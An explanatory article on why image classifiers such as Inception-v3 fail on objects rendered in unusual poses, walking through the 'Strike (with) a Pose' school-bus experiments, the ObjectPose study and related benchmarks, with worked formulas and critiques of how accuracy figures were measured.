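# Why image classifiers fail when objects are turned or lit in unusual ways

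## Image classifiers, training data and the orientation of objects

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues gave Inception-v3, a Google classifier widely used at the time, a photograph of a school bus lying on its side. It labelled the bus a snowplow with a confidence of 0.92. It labels an upright school bus correctly, with a confidence that rounds to 1.0.

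The bus lay on a snowy road. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) uses the picture as an example of systems failing on cases close to ones they handle well, and mentions both the unusual orientation and the unusual setting. Snowplows appear in snow, so one photograph is not enough to separate the effect of the surroundings from that of the tilt. Much of the research therefore relies on a renderer, a program that produces a two-dimensional image from a 3D model, a camera and lights. An experimenter can use it to tip the bus over and leave everything else unchanged.

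### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three for every pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue). The classifier computes one score per label from this grid, and a last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of label i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Every probability is then positive, and together they add up to 1. Suppose a classifier has only three labels and the overturned bus scores 4 for snowplow, 2 for school bus and 1 for garbage truck. The softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The label with the highest probability is the top-1 label, here snowplow, and its probability is the classifier's confidence.

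Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the classifier spreads all of its probability over the labels on the list even when the picture shows none of them. A confidence of 0.92 reflects how far one score exceeds the others, not a measured chance of being right.

Measured accuracy also depends on how many labels the classifier can choose from. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, offered each network two labels per picture and took the one with the higher score. Given a choice between school bus and garbage truck, the classifier in the example above would count as correct, although its top-1 label is wrong. Random guessing is right half the time with two labels but only one time in a thousand with a thousand labels, so accuracies from the two procedures can't be compared directly.

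### ImageNet

The usual thousand labels come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs used in a yearly competition from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They searched for the name of each category on image search engines, using synonyms and translations into several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the object. From 2012 the competition set held 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 for each label, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The labels are accurate, as the organisers found only five errors when they checked 1,500 test pictures by hand.

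Each photograph in ImageNet has a single label, and some also have a box around the object. These annotations do not record which way the object faces or whether it is upright. To make the set varied, the organisers encouraged workers to accept pictures with clutter, several objects or a partly hidden object, but they did not list orientation. The dataset therefore contains whatever poses people had photographed and put online.

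Training a classifier on these pictures means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its scores, so that it assigns a higher probability to the correct label. Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the thousand-label set, but the name can also refer to the larger collection behind the competition, which has 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories and is usually called ImageNet-21K. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) blame this ambiguity for a good deal of confusion.

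### Convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models

Inception-v3 is a convolutional network, a type of network that slides small filters across the picture. Each filter is a grid of weights that responds to one pattern, such as an edge in the first layer or something like a wheel in a later layer. A filter has the same weights at every position, so it responds to a wheel on the left of the picture just as it does to one on the right, and its output is a map of where the pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to those maps. Cohen and Welling (2016) explain in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that sharing weights across positions requires far fewer weights than connecting every input to every output.

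The vision transformer that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) describe in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* splits a picture into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. It processes the patches as a sequence, much as a language model processes words, and uses an operation called attention to combine information from any patches, however far apart. The design performed very well when trained on large amounts of data. For unusual poses, the choice between the two architectures has mattered little. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested both kinds of network, and all of them lost accuracy.

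Vision-language models learn from images and text together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an early example trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. CLIP computes one list of numbers for a picture and another for a phrase, and training brings the lists of matching pairs close together. To classify a picture of a bus, a user supplies phrases such as "a photo of a school bus" and "a photo of a snowplow" and takes the one that matches best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user can change the labels without retraining the model on labelled examples of each.

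Chat models such as Gemini, GPT-4 and Claude take a picture and a written question and answer in writing. Ollikka and colleagues asked them to choose between two names, answering in a word or two, and counted any other reply as wrong. The replies don't include a softmax over a list of objects, so they have no confidence score comparable to the 0.92 for the snowplow.

### Pose and rotation

An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera. Three numbers describe the position (sideways, up or down, and distance, which sets the object's size in the picture), and three angles describe the orientation. An object's canonical pose is the one in which people usually photograph it, such as a bus standing on its wheels.

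The three angles are yaw, pitch and roll. For a bus on a level road, yaw is rotation about a vertical axis, as when the bus turns a corner. Pitch tips its front up or down, as when it starts up a steep hill. Roll turns it about the line from its front to its back, so a roll of 90 degrees puts it on its side.

A renderer stores the bus as a mesh of small triangles, and changing the pose means moving every corner of every triangle. Alcorn and colleagues move a corner v to

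v′ = R_y R_p R_r v + T

where the three R's are 3 × 3 matrices for yaw, pitch and roll, and T is the change of position. The matrices apply from right to left, roll first, about axes that stay fixed in space. The order makes a difference. A bus that rolls by 90 degrees and then yaws by 90 degrees lies on its side, pointing across the road. With the yaw first and the roll second, about the same fixed axes, it ends up standing on its nose or its tail.

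Some rotations still give an ordinary view of an object. Abbas and Deny rotated their 3D objects about one axis at a time and left out yaw for a truck, because a truck on its wheels looks ordinary from any side. Unusual views of road vehicles come mainly from pitch and roll.

In-plane rotation turns an object within the plane of the picture, so the same surfaces stay visible. Out-of-plane rotation turns it in depth, so some surfaces disappear and others come into view. When a bus rolls onto its side, the camera's position determines which kind of rotation appears in the picture. A photo taken from straight ahead still shows the windscreen and headlights, rotated by 90 degrees. A photo taken from the side of the road shows the roof or underside instead of the row of windows.

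An image editor can produce an in-plane rotation from a single photograph, but an out-of-plane rotation requires a 3D model or another photograph because it needs pixels that the original does not contain. For in-plane rotation, Abbas and Deny also tested both turning the object against an upright background and turning the whole picture. The difference matters if a network uses the background to classify the object.

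### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be a picture, T a change to it, and f the function that a network computes. The network is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x)

so that the output stays the same. If moving the bus ten pixels to the right leaves all thousand probabilities as they were, the classifier is invariant to that shift. Most tests of pose ask for less than this, since they count only whether the top-1 label is correct and ignore changes in confidence.

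Equivariance means that the output changes in a known, matching way:

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

A program that measures the tilt of a bus is equivariant to in-plane rotation if turning the picture by 30 degrees adds 30 degrees to its answer. Cohen and Welling treat invariance as the special case in which the answer stays the same, and argue that equivariance in general is more useful inside a network. If an early layer discards the arrangement of wheels and windows, no later layer can check that they are in the right places for a bus. Convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations.

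Both formulas assume that T acts on the picture, which suits in-plane rotation. Out-of-plane rotation acts on the object, before the camera or renderer produces the picture. A side view of a bus does not determine what its underside looks like, so in general no operation on the pixels turns one view into the other. f must then give the same label to two pictures that may show none of the same surfaces.

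### What it means to fail on unusual poses

The claim that a classifier fails on unusual poses can mean that its average accuracy on them is low, that it misclassifies at least one view, or that the test views differ from those in the training data. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

Researchers measure average accuracy by fixing a rule for sampling poses, rendering the object in each pose and counting the correct labels. The accuracy drop is accuracy on usual views minus accuracy on unusual views, in percentage points. Both accuracies depend on the rule. Alcorn and colleagues sampled all three rotation angles at random from the full circle and also varied the distance, so many of their objects are both small and tilted. Abbas and Deny, in their main test, kept each object at a fixed distance, turned it about a single axis in steps of two degrees and set aside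 the views within ten degrees of upright. The same network can score very differently on these two sets of views.

A search, by contrast, needs only one failure. In the formulation of Alcorn and colleagues the aim is to find

w* = argmax f_t(R(w))

where w holds the six numbers of the pose, R is the renderer, and f_t is the probability of some wrong label t, say snowplow. If the wrong label comes out on top, w* is an adversarial pose: the object itself is unaltered, and the pose alone produces the error. A successful search proves that a failing view exists and leaves open how common such views are. A classifier that is right in 999 poses out of 1,000 still has something for a search to find.

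Random sampling has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss rare failures. Ollikka and colleagues rendered 180 random rotations of each of 51 objects and tested them on EfficientNet, a convolutional network that had done well on unusual poses. It labelled all 180 correctly for six of the objects. Even with no failures in 180 trials, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.65 per cent, so many adversarial poses could still exist. The team chose the failing views for its experiment from the random rotations, and distinguishes them from views found by a fine search.

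A view is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data on which the model was trained. Mucsányi and colleagues list worst-case test samples as one kind of out-of-distribution data, but a worst-case pose may not be out-of-distribution, because a search for failures can stop a few degrees away from a view that is common in the training photographs. Nobody can specify the distribution of poses in ImageNet, so the evidence is indirect. For a selection of their adversarial poses, Alcorn and colleagues retrieved the five most similar training photographs out of the roughly 1,300 with the correct label, and found that these mostly looked quite different from the poses. This suggests that the poses were out-of-distribution. However, they measured similarity using the internal features of AlexNet, an older classifier that also fails on such poses, so they could have missed a training photograph of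 an overturned bus.

Adding the views that a classifier gets wrong to its training set may help if they were missing from it. But if the classifier also fails on views that differ only slightly from those it was trained on, missing views cannot be the whole explanation.

Some systems give no label to unfamiliar pictures, typically when confidence falls below a threshold. This is the right outcome when none of the thousand labels fits the object. An overturned school bus does have a correct label, so a system that gives none has still failed to recognise it, though this is less dangerous than answering "snowplow". A threshold of 0.9 would not have prevented that answer. Alcorn and colleagues treat unfamiliar objects and familiar objects in unusual positions as separate problems, because a self-driving car has to estimate at least some properties of whatever is in front of it to limit the damage.

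Some views also make an object impossible for anyone to identify. Abbas and Deny mention a jeep seen from below, which could be any sort of car, and a hammerhead shark whose head is out of sight. Mistakes on such pictures lower a network's accuracy like any others, and counting them requires testing people on the same pictures.

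## The 2018 experiment with a rendered school bus

The photograph of the overturned bus came from the internet, but most of the evidence in *Strike (with) a Pose* comes from rendered pictures, for which Alcorn and colleagues could choose the pose. They rendered a 3D model of a school bus in two other unusual poses. Inception-v3 labelled one picture a garbage truck, with a confidence of 0.99, and the other a punching bag, with a confidence that rounds to 1.0. It labelled a rendered fire engine a school bus in one pose and a fireboat in another, both with a confidence of 0.98.

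The group, based at Auburn University and Adobe, posted the work online in 2018 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2019. In its best-known result, Inception-v3 misclassified 97 per cent of the poses. The meaning of this percentage depends on how the group made the pictures and chose the poses.

### The 3D models and the check against photographs

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept 30, each matching a different ImageNet label for something that could appear in traffic. Most are vehicles. The others include a traffic light, a park bench, a German shepherd, an umbrella and a pair of jeans. Each model has a mesh, made of 9,908 triangles on average, and a texture, a flat picture that the renderer wraps around the mesh to give it colour and detail. The group avoided public collections because most of them lack good textures.

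A classifier trained on photographs might fail on rendered pictures simply because they look artificial. To check this, the group rendered each object in 36 usual views, turning it about the vertical axis in steps of 30 degrees at distances of 4, 6 and 8 units from the camera. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23 per cent of these pictures correctly, compared with 77.45 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy varied little with distance, from 84.2 per cent at 4 units to 81.1 per cent at 8.

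The comparison with photographs is biased in favour of the 3D models, because the group had kept only those that Inception-v3 recognised well. It also used a different renderer and a white background, whereas the main experiment used a plain grey one. The main renderer produces better pictures, though, so the change of renderer probably matters little. The classifier recognises most of the objects when they are upright, so their artificial look can't by itself explain why it fails almost completely in other poses.

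In a second check, the researchers compared rendered pictures with photographs of the same objects in the same poses. For 17 extra 3D models, they found photographs of the exact product, such as a 2014 Mercedes, removed the object with an image editor and put the rendered version in its place. Inception-v3 gave both pictures the same top-1 label in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.43 per cent). Rendering changed the label in the other 16, even though the pose and background were the same.

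The group also took 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered the 3D models in the same poses. Inception-v3 misclassified 98.3 per cent of the renderings based on photographs that looked unlike those in ImageNet. It correctly labelled about 45 per cent of the renderings based on ordinary-looking photographs, so something other than the pose had probably caused many of the original errors on those photographs.

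### The search for a wrong label

Besides the six numbers of the pose, w, the renderer needs a mesh, a texture, a background, a camera and lights, which Alcorn and colleagues write together as φ. They held φ fixed, so in full the search looks for

w* = argmax f_t(R(w; φ))

where f_t is again the probability of a chosen wrong label t. The program renders the object in one pose after another and keeps the pose that gives t the highest probability.

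The group minimised the cross-entropy loss, L = −log f_t, which falls as f_t rises. For example, raising the probability of snowplow from 0.1 to 0.92 lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.08.

Gradient descent, the usual way to lower a loss, calculates how the loss responds to a slight change in each number, then moves all the numbers a short way in the direction that lowers it. This requires a derivative of the renderer, and ordinary renderers don't have a useful one. They take each pixel's colour from a single point of the scene, so moving a triangle slightly either leaves the pixel unchanged or switches it to another colour. The group compared three methods for dealing with this problem. All three began by trying 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 evenly spaced depths.

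Constrained random search needs no derivative. It takes the two depths at which the target label had the highest probability and samples 100 more random poses at depths between them.

The finite-difference method starts from the best of the 300 poses and estimates each slope from two extra pictures:

∂L/∂wᵢ ≈ [L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)] / h

with h = 0.001. If the loss is 1.6003 on one side and 1.5997 on the other, the slope is 0.6. The search then multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.001 and lowers wᵢ by 0.0006. It does this for all the numbers at once and takes 100 such steps. The group replaced each angle with its cosine and sine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as close together, which makes nine numbers instead of six.

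The third method uses a differentiable renderer, which blends neighbouring colours so that an approximate derivative exists. The search gets this derivative directly from the renderer.

For each object, the group targeted the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in earlier random sampling, and ran each search method 50 times per target. Constrained random search hit the target in a median of 78 per cent of runs, finite differences in 92 per cent and the differentiable renderer in 32 per cent. The median probabilities of the target label were 0.29, 0.41 and 0.22 respectively. These rates apply only to labels the classifier had already given the object, and getting it to give a bus an arbitrary label could be much harder.

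Finite differences need two pictures for each of nine numbers, so a run of 100 steps takes 1,800 pictures, while random search takes 100. This extra computation may explain some of the lead over random search. The result for the differentiable renderer is not directly comparable with the other two, because the group had to match its lighting by hand and subdivide the meshes beforehand. The renderer's slopes were also noisy. Using six cameras at once did not help, and cut the success rate for the bald eagle from 44 to 23 per cent.

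### Why simple search does well

As a function of pose, the loss has many separate valleys, so gradient descent, which only moves downhill, stops at the bottom of the nearest one. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports the same difficulty with flat pictures that could only be turned and shifted. Its experiments tried to raise the loss, and gradient methods got stuck on low peaks. Even with simple handwritten digits, the loss had large flat regions that gave these methods no direction to follow. The same methods reliably find errors when they can alter the pixels directly.

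Pose also involves very few numbers, so a search can work by trying scattered poses. For flat pictures there are only three numbers, one angle and two shifts, and in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), trying every point on a grid found the most failures. Refining the grid to 7,500 points, or about 20 values for each number, lowered accuracy only slightly further. With six numbers, the same spacing would take 64 million pictures. Random sampling needs far fewer when failures are common, as they are here, because it can find one without covering the whole space. By comparison, a colour picture 299 pixels square contains 268,203 numbers, far too many for a grid.

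The success of finite differences is consistent with this. Each run started from the best of 300 random poses, so random sampling had already found a promising region, and the gradient steps only had to lower the loss within it.

### Accuracy on random poses

To measure how common failures are, Alcorn and colleagues sampled a million random poses per object under each of three lighting settings. Accuracy was low in all three. Across the three million pictures of each object, Inception-v3 labelled the school bus correctly 3.48 per cent of the time, the jeep 0.29 per cent and the umbrella 49.88 per cent. The median accuracy for the 30 objects was 3.09 per cent, which gives the 97 per cent failure rate. The mean was 7.1 per cent, because the classifier did much better on a few objects than on the rest.

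All eight objects with an accuracy below 1 per cent are road vehicles, including a minivan, a minibus, a pickup and a police van. ImageNet has a separate label for each, so calling the minivan a minibus counts as an error, just like calling it a punching bag. Accuracy would be higher if any vehicle label counted as correct.

Alcorn and colleagues found that the classifier produced 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels across the 30 objects, 797 of them as wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.7. The median object received 240 different wrong labels at that confidence, even though its shape and texture never changed. A label counts even if it was the top answer for only one of three million pictures, so these numbers measure the variety of the errors, not how often each one occurs. The median confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for correct ones, so the snowplow error, at 0.92,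 was an extreme case.

### Changing one number at a time

The group then tested how far a correctly classified object can move before the label changes. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They varied one of the six numbers that define each pose, trying 100 new random values while keeping the other five fixed.

| Number changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
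|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

All entries are medians. For the last column, the group recorded the smallest change that caused an error from each starting pose, took the median over each object's 100 starting poses, and then took the median over the 30 objects. So for a typical object, about half of the starting poses had an error within roughly 8 degrees of pitch. This does not mean that an 8-degree tilt usually changes an object's label.

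The test may also have missed smaller changes in angle that make the classifier fail. A hundred random angles around a full circle are 3.6 degrees apart on average, and the group did not search between them.

The starting poses were random poses that the classifier got right, and its median confidence on such poses was only 0.41. Many of them were presumably tilted already. The classifier may tolerate a larger turn when a bus starts in its canonical pose, where confidence is close to 1.0. The table therefore shows that the correct regions of the pose space are small or ragged, but it does not show how far an upright object can be turned before the classifier fails.

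### Other networks

Two other networks also failed on pictures that Inception-v3 had misclassified, so these failures were not peculiar to Inception-v3. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 pictures that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9, and gave them to AlexNet and to ResNet-50, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The median error rates were 99.9 per cent for AlexNet and 99.4 per cent for ResNet-50.

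The AlexNet result is less impressive than it looks because, in a separate test, AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.67 per cent of random poses of the same objects. It would therefore have failed on almost any pictures of them. The networks also tended to make different mistakes on the same picture. Only 10.1 per cent of AlexNet's wrong labels and 27.7 per cent of ResNet-50's matched those of Inception-v3.

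The test with YOLOv3 is more informative because it has a baseline. YOLOv3 is an object detector, a program that draws a labelled box around each object it finds. It was trained on MS COCO, a different collection of photographs with 80 categories. Alcorn and colleagues used 13 objects that it recognised well in usual views. YOLOv3 was right on 81.03 per cent of the random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, but on only 24.5 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. Its accuracy on the school bus fell from 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent (4 of 1,350 pictures), while its accuracy on the umbrella fell only from 83 to 67 per cent.

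Inception-v3 and YOLOv3 tend to fail on the same poses, despite their different training data and tasks. The group suggests that the training photographs leave out unusual poses, or that the networks fail even when a familiar pose changes slightly. A third possibility is that some of the pictures show too little of the object for any program to identify it. The comparison with YOLOv3 does not rule this out, because the object is close to the camera in most of the poses that Inception-v3 gets right.

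### What the 97 per cent measures

Press coverage sometimes conflated the two main results. Gizmodo reported that the networks were wrong 97 per cent of the time when the objects' positions were "slightly altered", but that figure comes from poses drawn from the full range of angles and distances. Kunz (2019), in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, a summary on Adobe's research site, gives the percentage correctly but omits the sampling ranges, which greatly affect it.

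Distance is one reason. The object's depth varied evenly over 28 units. In the runs with the differentiable renderer, which Alcorn and colleagues set up to match the main experiment closely, the object was 2 to 30 units from the camera. If the main experiment used the same distances, as its equal range suggests, nearly four fifths of the poses were more than 8 units away, farther than any of the usual views. An object that just fills the width of the picture at 4 units takes up about 13 per cent of the width at 30 units, and less than 2 per cent of the area. The check on usual views included no upright objects that small, so we can't use it to calculate how much accuracy fell because of rotation alone.

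The edge of the picture also cut off some objects, since only their centres had to be inside the frame. At 8 units, the same object is half as wide as the picture. With its centre placed at random across the width, the left or right edge cuts off part of it in half of the samples. At 2 units, it is twice as wide as the picture and never fits.

Uniform sampling also makes upright views rare. Only about 3 per cent of samples have pitch and roll both within 22 degrees of zero, or both within 22 degrees of 180, which leaves the bus upright but facing the other way. A classifier that always recognised the bus in those poses, at every distance, and failed in all others would score about 3 per cent. Drawing the three angles separately also makes some orientations more likely than others. The line from the front of the bus to its back is within 30 degrees of vertical in a third of the samples, compared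 with 13 per cent if all orientations were equally likely.

Alcorn and colleagues avoided most of these problems in another test by placing 15 four-wheeled vehicles in the centre of the picture, near the camera, and changing only pitch and roll. In 83 per cent of the poses, Inception-v3 misclassified all 15. Its average accuracy on this set was therefore at most 17 per cent, and distance and cropping can't be the main reason. This is better evidence than the 97 per cent figure that rotation itself causes failures, although it covers only vehicles at one yaw angle. Abbas and Deny later used a similar rendering method with a fixed distance and rotation about one axis, and measured accuracy drops of 14.5 to 45.5 points. The drops rose to between 24.5 and 78.2 points when they combined rotation about all three axes with changes of size.

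The experiment did not test people, so it doesn't show how many of the misclassified pictures a person would have recognised. Anh Nguyen, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that people can easily recognise a taxi in poses where the network fails. That may be true of the pictures he had in mind, but a random sample also contains tiny taxis and taxis that are mostly out of the frame. Ollikka and colleagues later tested people on unusual poses and found that people with unlimited time outperformed the networks.

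Alcorn and colleagues motivate their work with a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white truck against a bright sky, a view they suggest might have been out-of-distribution. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. Its investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and recovered no camera images of the crash. The crash shows how dangerous it can be when a car fails to detect a vehicle, but it is not evidence that unusual poses cause such failures, because the truck was on its wheels and side-on to the car.

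## How accuracy depends on the angle, the axis and the size of the object

The 2018 experiment varied an object's rotation, distance and position all at once, so it can't show how much each one reduces accuracy. Abbas and Deny set out to separate these effects in a study posted in 2022 and published in 2023 in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. In their main dataset, ObjectPose, the object stays centred at a fixed distance, and only one angle changes at a time.

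### The ObjectPose dataset

ObjectPose has 17 objects, including an airliner, a tank, a barber chair, a shopping cart and a hammerhead shark. Abbas and Deny placed each object upright, chose three rotations for it, and turned it through a full circle in steps of two degrees, giving 180 poses per rotation. They rendered every pose against three backgrounds, two of them photographs that suit the object, such as a road for a garbage truck, and the third the plain grey that Alcorn and colleagues had used. This made 17 × 3 × 3 × 180 = 27,540 pictures. The 1,683 pictures in which the object is within ten degrees of upright serve as the usual views, and the other 25,857 are the unusual ones.

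The researchers began with about thirty 3D models and kept only those that ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90 per cent of the time in the usual views. ResNet-50 therefore scores 93 per cent on these views, compared with 76.1 per cent on ImageNet. Because of this selection, poor 3D models are unlikely to cause many of the errors on unusual views. The selection may also make the accuracy drop slightly larger, because a 3D model can pass if its upright view happens to suit the network, and it loses that advantage when turned.

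Abbas and Deny then tested 38 networks, with between 22 million and 645 million weights and training sets of about 1 million to 3.6 billion pictures. All of them were less accurate on the unusual views, by 14.5 to 45.5 points, and Abbas and Deny report a mean drop of 29.5 points. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures in addition to ImageNet, had the smallest drop. Networks with very large training sets generally did better than the rest.

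Accuracy also differs greatly between objects, which these averages do not show. In a separate test, Abbas and Deny turned each object about its roll and pitch axes together, using ten angles for each axis. Noisy Student labelled all 100 pictures of the forklift correctly, but mistook the mountain bike for a unicycle or a tricycle in some poses. It also mistook a cannon at 90 degrees for a harp or a guillotine, and a tank at 90 degrees for a shield.

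An object's shape explains some of this variation. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) describe a program for testing classifiers on rendered scenes and use it to test ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Orientation had little effect on its accuracy for a tennis ball or a baseball, but a large effect for a drill. Alcorn and colleagues had found Inception-v3 far more accurate on ball-like objects, which they left out of their main set. A ball has the same outline from every side, so turning it changes little except its visible surface markings.

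### Angle and axis

Accuracy falls as an object turns away from upright and is lowest at about 90 degrees, so these networks classify an object on its side less accurately than one that is upside down.

Geometry is a likely reason. From the side of the road, a bus that has rolled by 90 degrees shows only its roof or underside. At 180 degrees its windows and wheels are visible again, though upside down, and its outline is as long and low as before. The outline also matters for in-plane rotation, because a quarter turn makes a wide object tall and a half turn makes it wide again.

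Abbas and Deny found that rotating objects in the image plane, with the background kept upright, also lowered the accuracy of all the networks. Out-of-plane rotation lowered accuracy only slightly more for most networks, which is surprising because it hides some of an object's surfaces.

The comparison may understate the difference between in-plane and out-of-plane rotations. The rotation axes in ObjectPose are fixed to the object, not to the camera, and Abbas and Deny class all rotations about them as out-of-plane. But if the camera sees a truck exactly side-on, the truck's pitch axis points straight at the camera, so pitching the truck turns it within the plane of the picture. Some of the pictures classed as out-of-plane may therefore be close to in-plane ones.

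The in-plane result still helps find the cause of the errors, because in-plane rotation hides no part of the object. A person could recover the usual view by tilting their head. Errors on these pictures therefore can't be due to missing information, as they can when a shark's head is out of sight.

Out-of-plane rotation can also cause errors by bringing different parts of an object into view. Leclerc and colleagues recorded which parts of each object were visible when ResNet-18 classified it correctly, and found that accuracy on a coffee mug fell when the inside of the mug was showing. They suspected that the mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The label stayed the same across all the mixtures for only 20.7 per cent of the viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to label the object "coffee mug" when it contained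 coffee, while adding water made "bucket" and "cup" more likely. Some of the apparent effect of the angle is therefore due to the mug's contents, which can't be seen from the side.

### The background

The two versions of the in-plane test show that networks differ in how they use the background. Most of the weaker networks did better when the object turned and the background stayed upright. The best networks, including the Noisy Student networks and SWAG (a family trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures), did better when the background turned with the object.

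In two further tests, Abbas and Deny changed the background. Replacing the background photographs with plain grey lowered the accuracy of most networks on ObjectPose but raised that of the best. Turning the background behind an upright object made the weaker networks less accurate and had almost no effect on the best. Abbas and Deny conclude that the weaker networks use features of an upright background to help choose the label, while the best networks lose accuracy because a turned object doesn't match its upright background.

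The last result supports their account of the weaker networks but fits less well with their account of the best ones. An upright tank in front of a sideways landscape is also a mismatch, yet it didn't make the best networks less accurate. Perhaps the background affects these networks' answers only when the object is already hard to recognise.

Training could also explain why the best networks do well on turned pictures, since Noisy Student's training included rotated copies of whole pictures. This can't be the full explanation, because SWAG's training used only cropping and left-right flips. The way the pictures were prepared could also account for some of the advantage. Turning a square picture leaves its corners empty, so Abbas and Deny cropped these pictures to a circle and filled the corners with grey. This removed about a fifth of each picture, and the best networks do better without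 a background.

The backgrounds in ObjectPose all suit their objects, so the dataset does not test misleading surroundings such as the snow around the overturned bus. Leclerc and colleagues used a much wider range, placing their coffee mug in 408 rendered environments. ResNet-18 did best with skies, fields and mountains, and worst with indoor scenes and cities, where mugs are usually found. Clutter seems to be the reason, because accuracy fell when the background contained more edges. A suitable background can therefore help a classifier choose the right label but also make the object harder to pick out.

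### Size, and several changes at once

For the remaining tests, Abbas and Deny used only the grey background. They first turned each object by random angles about all three axes at once. Accuracy was 6 to 16.5 points lower than with rotation about a single axis.

The researchers then returned the objects to upright and moved them away from the camera until they could barely recognise them by eye. Most networks did much worse on these small objects, but the best lost only a little accuracy. When the researchers combined random sizes with rotation about three axes, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points lower than on the usual views. The best network still labelled 75 per cent of these pictures correctly.

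A simple formula predicts the combined result well for most of the networks:

P(correct when turned and scaled) = P(correct when turned) × P(correct when scaled)

If a network is right on 60 per cent of turned objects and 70 per cent of small ones, the formula predicts that it will be right on 42 per cent (0.6 × 0.7) of objects that are both turned and small.

The network's 42 per cent accuracy on objects that are both turned and small is what we would expect if the two kinds of failure were independent. The network fails on 40 per cent of turned objects and 30 per cent of small ones. Suppose it fails on the combination whenever it would fail on either change alone. Accuracy would then be 60 per cent if the failures overlapped as much as possible, because the second change would add no new errors, and 30 per cent if they never overlapped. Independent failures would overlap by chance on 12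 per cent of objects, which gives an accuracy of 42 per cent.

The formula implies that several small weaknesses can add up to a large one. A network that is right 90 per cent of the time under each of five independent changes would be right 59 per cent of the time when all five occur together, and 35 per cent of the time with ten. Abbas and Deny also conclude that networks should fail often when many unusual factors coincide, although they tested the formula only on the combination of rotation and size.

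The formula counts ordinary errors twice. If a network mislabels some objects even in the usual views, those errors lower both its accuracy on turned objects and its accuracy on small ones. Dividing the product by the accuracy on usual views corrects for this. For a network that scores 93 per cent on usual views, the correction raises the prediction in the example only from 42 to 45 per cent, but it matters more when the starting accuracy is lower.

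Real photographs provide a separate check. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) contains photographs of ten kinds of object, such as buses, chairs and boats, in which the pose, shape, texture, surroundings or weather differs from the training pictures. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the collection and added occlusion by pasting other things over part of the object. It also tested ResNet-50 on pictures with two unusual factors. The table compares the model's accuracy on these pictures with the formula's predictions, which are based on the results for each factor alone. ResNet-50 scored 83.9 per cent on the usual pictures.

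| Unusual factors | Predicted by the formula | Predicted after the correction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and surroundings | 49.5% | 59.0% | 43.5% |
| Pose and texture | 51.4% | 61.3% | 47.1% |
| Pose and weather | 54.4% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Pose and occlusion | 44.5% | 53.1% | 40.1% |

The measured accuracy is below both predictions in every row, and 13 to 16 points below the corrected one. On these photographs, two unusual factors together lower accuracy more than they would if they caused failures independently. The first version of the benchmark gave a similar result. Unseen poses lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.4 points and unusual surroundings by 6.5, but the two together lowered it by 24.5. Zhao and colleagues describe the factors as amplifying each other.

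However, photographs with two unusual factors generally show different objects in different places from photographs with one, so they may be harder for other reasons. Abbas and Deny avoided this problem by applying both changes to the same 3D models. Their results support the formula, but only for one pair of changes, and the photographs suggest that it may overestimate accuracy for other pairs.

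### Why accuracy was so much lower in 2018

In the 2018 experiment, Inception-v3 labelled a median of only 3.09 per cent of poses correctly, which seems much worse than a mean drop of 29.5 points. Much of the difference disappears when the two experiments cover similar poses. When Abbas and Deny combined rotation around three axes with changes of size, as the 2018 experiment had, the worst network lost 78.2 points, so its accuracy on those pictures was at most 21.8 per cent.

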